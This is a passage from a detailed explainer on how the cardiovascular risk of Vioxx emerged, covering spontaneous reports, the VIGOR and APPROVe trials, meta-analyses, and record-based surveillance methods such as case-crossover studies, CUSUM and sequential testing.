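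The fourth patient shows how such a report can mislead. The man, also 86, went to a cardiologist with chest pain. The cardiologist thought his heart was an unlikely cause and prescribed Vioxx for possible muscle pain. The pain grew worse, and he died about ten days after starting the drug. Lareb noted that he may already have had an acute heart problem when he received the prescription, in which case the heart problem led to the prescription rather than being caused by the drug.

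All four had existing heart or circulatory disease. Lareb concluded that the number of reports was a reason to keep monitoring the drug closely. It also discussed the VIGOR results, so the reports were not the only grounds for concern.

The warning reached Dutch doctors a few months later in Gebu's *Rofecoxib (Vioxx®) en mogelijke cardiale bijwerkingen* (2001), a notice in the country's independent drug bulletin. By then Lareb had 83 reports and five deaths, all within about ten days of starting Vioxx. The bulletin said a causal link was uncertain, but advised vigilance based on the reports and the side effects listed on the American label. It also noted that only two of the five patients who died had taken the drug for osteoarthritis, its only approved use in the Netherlands, and said intensive marketing risked wider use.

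The Dutch signal was therefore real, and it pointed to a heart risk three and a half years before the withdrawal. But it rested on a few sudden deaths among old and ill people, and it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or how many it caused.

Ralph Edwards, the director of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, thought critics were wrong to blame the methods. In *Better decisions and communication needed rather than regulation* (Edwards, 2005), he argued that Vioxx had exposed problems of decision-making and communication, not scientific ones. Edwards had helped to develop the methods and so had an interest in defending them, but he also warned against treating database mining as the solution. Events in Australia give his argument some support. The country's advisory committee on side effects issued an alert about Vioxx and the heart in October 2003, but prescriptions kept rising until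 late 2004. Better communication might have changed that, but regulators still could not have learned the size of the risk from the reports, which did not contain it.

### Too few reports, then too many

Doctors fail to report most side effects. The systematic review *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) covers 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in those studies looked intensively for drug reactions, for example by monitoring hospital patients, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Even for specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share that went unreported was 85%.

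These figures may well be too optimistic for a harm like Vioxx's, because the studies counted reactions that someone had linked to a drug. They would not count a heart attack as an unreported reaction if neither the patient nor the doctor had thought of Vioxx.

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals do not report. The most common reasons were not knowing what or how to report, which came up in 86% of the studies, and lack of time or interest, in 85%. In 46%, some respondents believed that drugs on the market must already be safe. In 45%, some were afraid of looking foolish or would report only when sure. In 34%, some believed that nobody can tell whether a drug caused a particular reaction. That belief was correct for a heart attack in a patient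 taking Vioxx, so it is hard to change through training.

More reports would not necessarily fill this gap. The European Union's database now receives more of them, but according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the growth seems to come mainly from patients and other non-professionals describing non-serious reactions.

The PRR is distorted when people report some combinations of a drug and an event much more readily than others, as they do after publicity. Low reporting alone does not distort it. If doctors reported exactly 6% of every kind of event for every drug, the shares would stay the same, but the counts would be smaller and so more affected by chance.

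The Australian database gained 215 reports on Vioxx in 2003 and another 215 in 2004. Heart attacks accounted for 9 of the reports in 2003 and 36 in 2004, and the PRR rose from 5.25 to 14.00 within a year. The news about the drug had changed during that time, although the drug had not become more dangerous. Reports made after the withdrawal are the obvious explanation for most of the jump, but the annual totals do not show how many of the 36 arrived then.

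The effect was even larger in VigiBase, where an EB05 of 48 was far beyond any plausible relative risk for Vioxx, given that APPROVe found a doubling. Reports rose sharply in two separate quarters, in 2006 and 2008, long after the drug was withdrawn. Patadia and colleagues suggest that doctors may have felt vindicated or obliged to report once regulators had confirmed the danger, and ask whether lawyers encouraged patients to report old heart attacks. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not examine who sent the reports or why. Drug novelty, media coverage and legal changes can all affect reporting, and according to *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, it is impossible to separate their contributions.

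Late reports can also make the next harmful drug harder to find. When an analyst later checks another painkiller, the comparison group of "all other medicines" includes the heart attacks reported for Vioxx. Those reports raise the group's share of heart attacks, so the painkiller's share looks less unusual. Analysts can remove the Vioxx reports, but only if they know about the problem.

### What reports are good at finding

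A rare and striking event can be detected from very few reports. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe reaction usually caused by a drug, large areas of skin die and peel away. Doctors underreport even this. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years, of which only 4%, or about 27, reached the national reporting programme. If three of those reports were for the same new drug, and the expected number for that drug was 0.01, the simple shrinkage model would give a ratio of about 7 and an EB05 just above 2. That would be enough for a signal, although the six Australian reports of heart attacks were not.

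Reports also work well when the event follows soon after the drug, because the timing gives the doctor or patient a reason to suspect the drug. Seven of the eight Dutch patients with heart problems fell ill within days of starting Vioxx, several within hours. The eighth, a man with heart failure, had taken it for seven weeks. Vioxx had been on sale in the Netherlands for only about six months, so no report could yet have described a heart attack after a year or more of use. The timing of such a heart attack would also have given a doctor no reason to suspect Vioxx.

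A single patient can sometimes provide good evidence. A 69-year-old Dutch man had chest pain and a fast, irregular heartbeat two hours after taking Vioxx, about when the drug's level in the blood peaks. He took it again, and the symptoms came back. Doctors call this a positive rechallenge. It can be strong evidence that a drug caused a reaction that passes when the patient stops taking it, but nobody could safely try it after a heart attack.

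## What the clinical trials showed, and when

Merck's trials could show what reports could not, because they counted heart attacks in groups of known size and assigned patients to Vioxx at random. By March 2000, one trial had found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking another painkiller. The drug stayed on sale for four more years, partly because doctors disagreed about whether Vioxx had caused the extra heart attacks or the other painkiller had prevented some.

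### Study 090

Study 090 tested Vioxx at a low dose, 12.5 mg a day, in people with osteoarthritis of the knee. For six weeks, 390 patients took Vioxx, 392 took an older painkiller called nabumetone and 196 took a placebo. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001) reports six serious cardiovascular events in the Vioxx group (1.5%), two in the nabumetone group (0.5%) and one in the placebo group (0.5%).

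Even if Vioxx had no effect, six or more of the nine events would fall in the Vioxx group about one time in ten. Study 085, an almost identical trial with 1,042 patients, had one event on Vioxx, two on nabumetone and none on placebo. Together the two trials give a relative risk of about 2, but with only 12 events the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 6.5.

Merck submitted Study 090 to FDA in 2000, the year after approval, and had already started VIGOR when the study ended, although critics have described it as a warning that Merck had before approval. The study found a weak sign of harm, but at a quarter of the dose used in VIGOR.

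### VIGOR

VIGOR was much larger. Between January and July 1999, doctors at 301 centres in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Each day, 4,047 of them took 50 mg of Vioxx, twice the maximum approved for long-term use, and 4,029 took 1,000 mg of naproxen. The median follow-up was nine months. Merck hoped the results would persuade FDA to remove the stomach warning from the label. The trial had no placebo group because a placebo would have left people with a painful disease untreated for months.

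Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000. Li's *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* analysed them for the agency's outside advisers. The table shows how many patients had each outcome, using the heart attack counts in the FDA's files.

| Outcome in VIGOR | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar event | 56 | 121 |
| The same, with serious complications | 16 | 37 |
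| Heart attack | 20 | 4 |
| Confirmed serious clotting event, including heart attack and stroke | 45 | 19 |
| Any serious adverse event | 378 | 315 |
| Death | 22 | 15 |

Serious stomach complications occurred in 21 fewer patients on Vioxx than on naproxen, but serious clotting events occurred in 26 more. The relative risk for clotting events was 2.37 (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.06), and Li saw "clear evidence" that this dose of Vioxx carried a higher cardiovascular risk than naproxen. More patients on Vioxx also had a serious adverse event of any kind, so the benefit to the stomach did not leave the group better off overall.

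Doctors who read the journal article got a different impression. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, November 2000) described heart attacks as less common on naproxen (0.1% against 0.4%, a relative risk of 0.2). The same numbers mean that heart attacks were four to five times as common on Vioxx.

### Could naproxen explain the difference?

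Merck's explanation was that naproxen had protected the heart and Vioxx had not affected it. This naproxen hypothesis had some basis, because high-dose naproxen can keep platelets from clumping, which is how aspirin prevents heart attacks. In data cited by Mukherjee and colleagues, naproxen reduced clumping by 93%, almost the same as low-dose aspirin, compared with about 80% for ibuprofen and 40% for diclofenac. Bombardier and colleagues wrote that independent committees reviewed clotting events because the trial's plan had allowed for fewer of them on drugs like naproxen.

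If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented 16 of the 20 heart attacks that would otherwise have occurred. Critics objected that this 80% reduction would make naproxen about three times as effective as aspirin.

No large trial had compared naproxen with a placebo, but researchers could look for a protective effect in medical records. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues pooled 11 such observational studies in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) and found a relative risk of 0.86 for heart attacks on naproxen (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.99). A 14% reduction would have turned the 20 heart attacks in VIGOR's Vioxx group into about 17, but the naproxen group had 4. VIGOR's published interval for naproxen against Vioxx was 0.1 to 0.7, which excludes even the lower limit of the pooled interval, 0.75. Studies funded by Merck found more protection than the others.

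The pooled estimate may somewhat understate naproxen's benefit. Most of the studies used prescription records, which don't show how regularly people took the drug. Occasional use gives little protection, because a drug has to block platelets almost continuously to prevent clots. Nearly all VIGOR patients took their tablets regularly, but regular use would have to increase the benefit enormously to reach 80%.

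A mixture of causes fits the result better. If Vioxx doubled the risk and naproxen lowered it by 14%, the risk on Vioxx would be 2/0.86, or about 2.3, times the risk on naproxen. That is well within VIGOR's published confidence interval, which runs from about 1.4 to 10 when inverted to compare Vioxx with naproxen. Chance and the high dose could explain why the observed ratio was higher than 2.3.

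Mukherjee and colleagues also compared the heart attack rate on Vioxx in VIGOR, 0.74% a year, with the rate in the placebo groups of four aspirin trials, 0.52%. The difference could be due to Vioxx, but it could also be due entirely to the VIGOR patients' rheumatoid arthritis, which, as they acknowledged, itself raises the risk of heart attack.

Merck still defended the naproxen hypothesis after the withdrawal. Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist who had co-written the VIGOR article, said that naproxen had behaved like aspirin in an experimental model of clotting, Pink Sheet reported. A weaker claim, that naproxen is safer for the heart than similar drugs, has also had support and may well be true, but it would not make Vioxx harmless. In February 2005, FDA's advisers recommended leaving naproxen out of any heart warnings for NSAIDs, according to Pink Sheet's *Naproxen Could Serve As NSAID Safety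 Trial Standard, Advisory Panel Says*.

### The three missing heart attacks

The VIGOR article reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, while the FDA's files listed 20. Adding the other three raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5, which hardly changes the overall result. The three matter more to a reassuring claim that Bombardier and colleagues made about most patients.

About 4% of the patients had a history of heart disease or stroke that called for low-dose aspirin but were not taking it. This group had 8 of the 21 heart attacks reported in the article, and all 8 were in patients taking Vioxx. Among the other patients, the article reported no significant difference between the drugs. A doctor could easily conclude that Vioxx was safe for anyone who did not need aspirin.

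All three missing heart attacks were in patients who did not need aspirin. Including them raises that group's count on Vioxx from 9 to 12, against 4 on naproxen, and the relative risk from 2.25 to 3. If the drugs were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur about 27% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time. The difference is still not significant under the usual 5% test, but it is much harder to dismiss as chance. Li also found a significant excess of all serious clotting events among patients in this group who took Vioxx, with a relative risk of 1.89 (1.03 to 3.45).

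In December 2005 the editors of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the article, issued an "expression of concern" saying that at least two of its authors had known about the missing data more than four months before publication. The authors replied that they were right to exclude the three heart attacks because these came after a cut-off date set in advance. They added that they had left out a stroke in the naproxen group for the same reason and had given the FDA the full figures. The editors answered that the article never mentioned this date. They also objected that the cut-off for heart problems was earlier than the one for stomach problems, so the trial had counted the drug's benefits for longer than its harms.

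The authors' reply justifies leaving the three cases out of the main analysis, but not failing to mention them in an article that reassured doctors about most patients. However, the journal had its own reputation to protect. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2006 that the editors had timed their statement to draw attention away from testimony in which one of them acknowledged that lax editing might have helped misleading claims get published. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) examines both the journal's and FDA's conflicts of interest. Neither side disputes that the heart attacks happened, and from February 2001 anyone could find the full results in the papers for FDA's advisory meeting.

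### APPROVe

APPROVe, the polyp trial, compared Vioxx with a placebo, which VIGOR had not done. Between February 2000 and November 2001, doctors at 108 centres enrolled about 2,600 people who had recently had a polyp removed. Half were to take 25 mg of Vioxx a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and half a placebo, for three years.

The trial was already under way when the VIGOR results came out, and Peter Kim of Merck said the company added a cardiovascular safety measure after that. An outside board monitored safety, and specialists checked each suspected clotting event without knowing which treatment the patient had taken.

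*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported confirmed clotting events in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Most of the difference came from heart attacks (21 on Vioxx, 9 on placebo) and strokes. Ten patients died in each group. The safety board and the trial's steering committee recommended stopping the trial in September 2004, about two months before its planned end.

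Naproxen could not explain this result, because the trial did not give it to the comparison group. The result also applied to a dose that many patients took for long periods. Merck paid for the trial, held the data and employed five of the paper's authors, but any bias from this would favour finding the drug safe.

### Did the risk begin only after 18 months?

Bresalier and colleagues split the confirmed events at 18 months, when Merck said the extra risk began:

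| Period | Events on Vioxx (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |

The confidence interval for the first 18 months includes a doubling of the risk, so the figures for that period are not evidence that Vioxx was safe. The researchers also chose the 18-month dividing line after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the contrast between the two periods.

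The placebo group's event rate fell by two-thirds in the second period, even though the patients were getting older, while the rate on Vioxx rose by less than a third. The fall in the placebo group accounted for about four-fifths of the change in relative risk. If the placebo group had had its overall rate of 0.78 in both periods, the relative risks would have been about 1.7 and 2.2. Those figures look much more like a steady risk than one that suddenly appears after a year and a half.

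Bresalier and colleagues supported their claim with a statistical test of whether the relative risk changed over time, which gave a p-value of 0.01. (The p-value here is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the relative risk did not really change.) In 2006 the journal published a correction because the test the researchers said they had used actually gave 0.07.

The main analysis also stopped counting a patient's events 14 days after the last tablet. More patients stopped taking Vioxx than placebo (32% against 25%), and high blood pressure was a common reason. If the people who stopped were at higher risk, the analysis would have left out some of the heart attacks that Vioxx helped cause.

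The trial's final report, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included follow-up of 84% of the participants for at least a year after treatment ended. Researchers counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular, bleeding-related or unknown causes. There were 59 in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group, and the rate on Vioxx was 1.79 times the rate on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.73). The ratio did not change substantially over time, and the researchers judged the data compatible with an early increase in risk that lasted for a year after treatment.

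BMJ's *New APPROVE data confirm vioxx cardiovascular risk* (2009) went further and listed early risk as one of the trial's main lessons, which the data are not strong enough to support. In MDedge's *Merck trial confirms Vioxx's CV toxicity*, John Baron, who led the final analysis, said the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when the risk began and ended. Merck's Doug Watson made a similar point in The Pharma Letter's *Lancet study shows CV risks persisted one year after Vioxx was stopped* (2008).

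The final report describes the increase in risk in the first year after treatment as not significant. The Pharma Letter reported that the risk was still double in that year, with 34 cases against 18, but Bresalier and colleagues had published those numbers for the treatment period. Subtracting them from the final totals leaves about 25 cases against 16 for the time after treatment.

Other trials also suggest that the risk began earlier than Merck said. VIGOR's difference appeared within months, although at a higher dose and against naproxen. Jüni and colleagues found a relative risk of 2.33 in trials shorter than six months (0.90 to 6.03) and 2.17 in longer ones (1.03 to 4.59). Reicin argued that VIGOR's early difference suggested an effect of naproxen, because in APPROVe the groups had separated only after 18 months. The argument depends on that delay, which APPROVe never firmly established.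 The risk probably began well before 18 months, but the trials cannot show whether it began in the first few weeks.

### Adding the trials together

The two best-known analyses combining the Vioxx trials appeared after the drug was withdrawn. Both used cumulative meta-analysis, which recalculates the pooled result after each new trial. This shows when the evidence would have become strong if someone had been combining the results as they came out.

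Jüni and colleagues published a meta-analysis in November 2004, five weeks after the withdrawal. They combined the heart attack counts from 18 trials of Vioxx for arthritis and back pain, all sponsored by Merck. The trials before VIGOR had recorded 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients, with no sign of an excess on Vioxx. VIGOR added 24, and the p-value for the combined trials fell from 0.86 to 0.07. Study 090 added four more, which lowered it to 0.03.

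By the end of 2000 the trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks. The relative risk of a heart attack with Vioxx was 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 4.33. If Vioxx made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large, about 2.6 standard errors on the log scale, about one time in a hundred. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

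VIGOR supplied nearly half of the 52 heart attacks, which weakens the finding and brings back the question about naproxen. Jüni and colleagues separated the trials by comparison group, using all the data up to 2001. The relative risk was 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) against naproxen, 1.55 (0.55 to 4.36) against other NSAIDs, and 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) against placebo.

The placebo result alone shows no sign of harm, but it is also compatible with a tripling of the risk. Jüni and colleagues tested whether the three results differed by more than chance and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.41), but the test could easily have missed a real difference. The relative risk against naproxen was 2.8 times the relative risk against placebo, the ratio expected if naproxen prevented almost two-thirds of heart attacks. A rough 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.7 to 11, so the trials are compatible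 both with no naproxen effect and with one large enough to explain all the excess risk seen against naproxen. The case against the naproxen hypothesis therefore rests mainly on the observational studies.

Jüni and colleagues also found a higher relative risk in trials where outside experts had reviewed the heart events (3.88) than in the rest (0.79). They suggested that the other trials had misclassified some heart attacks. That is possible, but VIGOR had outside review, so naproxen could explain part of this difference too.

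In 2001, Merck had pooled 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients and found no significant increase in a combined measure of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, compared with either placebo or NSAIDs other than naproxen. Jüni and colleagues argued that such a combined measure could hide a rise in heart attacks, and their own data showed almost no increase in strokes (relative risk 1.02). Still, a careful reader in 2001 had to take Merck's analysis seriously, because it was much larger than any other published set of placebo comparisons.

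The second analysis came in 2009 from Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues. They used only placebo-controlled trials, which removed the problem of naproxen, and had individual patient data from 30 trials with 20,152 people, which Merck had to release in lawsuits. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that six of the trials, with 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, had never been published.

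| Data available by | Heart attack, any comparison group (Jüni and colleagues) | Clotting event or death, placebo only (Ross and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) |
| June 2001 | – | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) |
| December 2001 | 2.24 (1.24–4.02) | – |
| April 2002 | – | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) |
| September 2004 | – | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) |

In June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal, the excess in the placebo-controlled trials barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.05 and a lower confidence limit of 1.00. Testing again after every new trial also makes a false alarm more likely. By April 2002 the evidence was firmer, with a p-value of 0.02.

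Ross and colleagues' choice of outcome can be criticized because it included deaths from any cause and any clotting event that the trials' doctors reported, whether or not specialists had confirmed it. Merck's Alzheimer's trials had more deaths on Vioxx, mostly not from heart disease, so part of the excess may be unrelated to clots. But doctors in these trials usually did not know who was taking Vioxx, so reporting errors would be more likely to obscure a difference between the groups than to create one.

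Merck's spokesman Ron Rogers told MDedge that the study's researchers had used "flawed methods" and reached the wrong conclusions. Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been* discloses that all of the researchers had been paid as consultants for people suing Merck. In a letter published with *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a lawyer for Merck wrote that one of them, Harlan Krumholz, and his assistants would receive roughly $300,000 for such work. These payments gave the researchers a financial interest, which is a good reason to examine their choice of outcome closely. But the trials were Merck's own, and Jüni and colleagues, who declared no conflict of interest, had also found evidence of harm.

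### What a fair reader could have concluded

At the end of 2000, Merck and FDA had more evidence about Vioxx's heart risk than ordinary doctors did. Doctors had the VIGOR article, which reported 17 heart attacks on Vioxx against 4 on naproxen and gave an explanation that favoured Vioxx. Merck and FDA had all 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group, the wider count of clotting events and Study 090. Jüni and colleagues later calculated a relative risk of heart attack of 2.30 for the end of 2000, but many doctors could not have calculated it at the time, because the analysis dated each trial from when its data first reached FDA, a conference or a journal.

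Someone with all of that information could have been nearly certain that 50 mg of Vioxx led to more heart attacks than naproxen. It was also more likely than not that Vioxx itself was part of the cause, because it was known to affect prostacyclin and naproxen would have had to be implausibly protective to explain the whole difference. But this was not proven, since the placebo comparisons were inconclusive and only one of the 11 observational studies of naproxen had appeared.

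A patient who could take either drug had a higher risk of heart attack on Vioxx than on naproxen, whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. But Vioxx was easier on the stomach, which still mattered, especially for people prone to ulcers. The evidence at the end of 2000 therefore justified a prominent warning, particularly against long-term use of the high dose, and a placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart attacks. It was probably too weak to justify withdrawing the drug, because there was so little evidence about the standard dose.

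By mid-2001 the FDA had made its reviewers' findings public. In August, Mukherjee and colleagues said the data raised "a cautionary flag" and called for further trials. Outside readers had good reason to be suspicious but still could not separate the effects of the two drugs. Merck also held the unpublished trials, and could have found in them the borderline excess over placebo that Ross and colleagues later reported. This was one more reason to run a trial focused on the heart and to publish the missing data immediately.

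The case for naproxen as the full explanation weakened further in 2002, when six more observational studies appeared. The label warned of the heart risk from that April, but it also included two placebo-controlled studies that showed no difference in risk, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* (2002). Merck drew up a protocol for a study of heart outcomes that year, its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) reported.

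In September 2004 the polyp trial first provided enough evidence to conclude that 25 mg of Vioxx a day caused heart attacks and strokes, and that it roughly doubled the risk of a serious clotting event over about three years. Trials of other coxibs soon also found more heart problems among patients taking the drugs than among those taking a placebo, which led the FDA to review the whole class in February 2005.

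## Searching medical records for drug risks

While Merck's trials were still running, health insurers and family doctors already had computer records showing who had taken Vioxx and who had had a heart attack. Active surveillance means systematically searching existing records like these for harms, without waiting for anyone to report them. Analysts link each patient's prescriptions to that patient's diagnoses. If a woman collects 30 tablets on 1 March and goes into hospital with a heart attack on 20 March, she contributes one event and about three weeks of use. Analysts add up the time over all users to get person-years, which a database of spontaneous reports lacks, and can then calculate the rate of heart attacks.

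The records have gaps because most of them exist so that hospitals and pharmacies can get paid. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, note that the records usually omit smoking, drinking, body weight and medicines given in hospital. These gaps make confounding hard to remove, and researchers have tried several ways to deal with it.

### Comparing people who had heart attacks with people who did not

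Graham's team searched the Kaiser Permanente records using a nested case-control design. They began with 1,394,764 members who had collected an NSAID between 1999 and 2001, and analysed 8,143 who had a serious heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. For each case, they randomly chose about four controls from the same group who had the same age, sex and region and had not had a heart attack by the date of the case's heart attack or death.

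The researchers then looked up what each case and control was taking on that day. If Vioxx had no effect, it should have been as common among the cases as among the controls. The controls can replace the denominator because they are a random sample of everyone still at risk, so a drug's share of the controls reflects its share of the person-years.

| Drug on the day | Cases | Controls | Adjusted odds ratio against Celebrex (95% confidence interval) |
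|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 126 | 491 | 1 |
| Vioxx, any dose | 68 | 196 | 1.59 (1.10–2.32) |
| Vioxx, up to 25 mg a day | 58 | 188 | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) |
| Vioxx, more than 25 mg a day | 10 | 8 | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) |

The raw odds ratio for any dose, which in this design estimates the relative risk, is (68/196)/(126/491), or about 1.35. Adjusting for past heart trouble, heart medicines and other differences raised it to 1.59, because the Celebrex users were already less healthy. Without the adjustment the result was not statistically significant, so the main finding depends on how well the researchers measured those differences.

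The estimated risk also depends on the comparison group. Compared with people who had stopped taking NSAIDs more than two months earlier, Vioxx users had an odds ratio of 1.34 (0.98 to 1.82), and Celebrex users had one of 0.84 (0.67 to 1.04). Celebrex probably did not protect the heart, because in a trial that the US National Cancer Institute halted in December 2004, heart attacks and strokes were 2.5 times as common on 400 mg of the drug a day. Some of the gap between the two drugs in the Kaiser records may therefore reflect differences between patients that the adjustment missed or overcorrected.

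The high-dose estimate is based on only 18 people, and that small number accounts for nearly all of its uncertainty. Three fewer cases would have cut the raw ratio from 4.9 to 3.4. The cohort's size does little to reduce the uncertainty, because only 26,748 of its 1.39 million members took Vioxx.

The records did not reliably show who smoked or took low-dose aspirin, so the researchers telephoned a sample of the controls. Of those taking Vioxx, 7% smoked and 23% took aspirin, compared with 9% and 19% of those taking Celebrex. Differences that small could not explain an odds ratio of 1.59, although the Vioxx figures came from only 81 respondents.

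The study also gave evidence against Merck's naproxen hypothesis. People taking naproxen had slightly more heart attacks than people who had stopped taking NSAIDs (1.14, with a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.30).

### Comparing patients with themselves

Adjustment works only for differences that researchers have measured. A case-crossover study avoids this problem by including only people who had a heart attack and comparing their use of the drug just before it with their use at earlier times. A patient's genes and family history are the same in both periods, and smoking habits usually are too, so they cannot distort the comparison.

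*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at Utrecht University, applied both designs to the records of British family doctors. The researchers identified 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. The case-crossover analysis compared the three months before each event with up to four earlier three-month periods. Patients were taking Vioxx in 42% of the periods just before an event and 29% of the earlier ones. The case-control analysis compared current users with people whose last prescription was more than six months old.

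To find out when the risk would have become visible, the researchers repeated both analyses using only the data from the first year after launch, then the first two years, and so on.

| Data used | Case-control ratio | Case-crossover ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.51 (0.06–4.33) | No significant result |
| First two years | 1.48 (0.95–2.32) | 3.94 (1.88–8.25) |
| First three years | 1.46 (1.18–1.81) | – |
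| Whole period | 1.18 (1.08–1.29) | 1.83 (1.53–2.18) |

The case-crossover design gave a signal after two years, in the spring of 2001, and the case-control design gave one after three years. But the estimate of 3.94 is about twice the relative risk in APPROVe, and the drug's rising popularity could have produced much of it.

Suppose a new drug is harmless, and 10% of older patients take it one winter and 20% the next. Patients who have heart attacks in the second winter will be more likely to be taking it then than they were a year earlier, because use has doubled among all older patients. The case-crossover ratio for this harmless drug would be (0.20/0.80)/(0.10/0.90), or 2.25.

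The Utrecht researchers acknowledge that rising use inflates the estimate, but their analysis does not correct for it. *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases*, a systematic review, describes three other case-crossover studies with the same omission. US pharmacies dispensed more than two and a half times as many Vioxx prescriptions a month in 2000 as in 1999. If British use grew nearly as fast, it would have greatly inflated the early estimate. A trend that would give a harmless drug a ratio of 1.9 would be enough to remove the signal, because dividing by 1.9 lowers the estimate to 2.1 and the lower confidence limit to 1.

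Long-term use can also inflate the ratio. In *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, Kubota and Kelly (2023) simulated patients who took a drug for at least 60 days and whose true relative risk was 4.0. The standard case-crossover analysis gave ratios as high as 7.8. In the Utrecht study, more than a third of the current users who had an event had been taking Vioxx continuously for over six months.

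Researchers can measure the effect of rising use by making the same comparison in similar people who did not have a heart attack. For valdecoxib, another coxib, the ratio in those people was 4.5 early in the drug's time on the market. A case-time-control study removes the trend by dividing the patients' ratio by the comparison group's ratio. According to the Utrecht researchers, Abbasi and colleagues applied this method to Danish records and found that it could have detected the risk from Vioxx after a year and a half. This is better evidence for early detection than the British figure of 3.94, because the method corrects for the most obvious bias.

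The British case-control ratio of 1.18 may well be too low. APPROVe's follow-up suggested that the risk persisted for a year after treatment, so some of the past users in the comparison group may still have been at higher risk. Some may also have stopped taking Vioxx because they were developing heart trouble. The ratio was close to 1 in the first month of continuous use and reached 1.28 (1.08 to 1.52) after three to six months, much earlier than the 18 months after which Merck said the risk began.

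### Counting heart attacks across a population

Brownstein and colleagues counted heart attack admissions at the two Boston hospitals each month, without comparing people who took Vioxx with people who did not. They analyzed the counts with CUSUM, a method factories use to detect when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. CUSUM adds up how far each month's count is above a target, so a run of slightly high months can trigger an alarm even if no single month looks unusual.

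The researchers based the target on admissions in 1997 and 1998 and set the threshold to allow one false alarm every 50 months on average. The first alarm came in January 2000. If monitoring had begun in January 1999, chance alone would have produced an alarm by then nearly one time in four. The second alarm is very hard to attribute to chance, because it began in November 2000 and lasted 48 months, until the month after the withdrawal.

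Other changes could still explain it. The heart attack rate had already risen by about 5% between 1997 and 1998, before either coxib was on sale. A more sensitive blood test for heart attacks could also have raised the count. The yearly rate closely followed national prescriptions of the two coxibs, with a correlation of 0.93, but that figure comes from only nine years of data, and any two series that rise to a peak around 2001 and then fall will be strongly correlated.

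The researchers found that admissions for appendicitis, for pneumonia and influenza, and for a weakened main artery in the abdomen had not followed the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the hospitals were simply treating a larger share of Boston's patients, but it does not rule out a change that affected only heart disease. Linking the admissions to prescriptions would have been a much stronger test, because a rise caused by Vioxx should appear only among people taking it.

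### Why monthly checks need a stricter test

The Kaiser researchers analysed their data once, but a surveillance system has to keep checking as new records arrive. Each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. If a harmless drug is tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten evenly spaced checks of the accumulating data and about 32% after 50, and it approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

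A sequential test allows for this by setting a higher boundary. The most common such test in drug and vaccine monitoring is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, analysts calculate the boundary before they start, from the number of checks they plan and the amount of data they expect at each. They choose it so that the chance of ever crossing it is 5% if the drug is harmless.

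At each check, analysts score how much better a raised risk fits the data than no added risk. If *c* is the number of heart attacks among users and *μ* is the number expected without the drug, the simplest version is:

score = *c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

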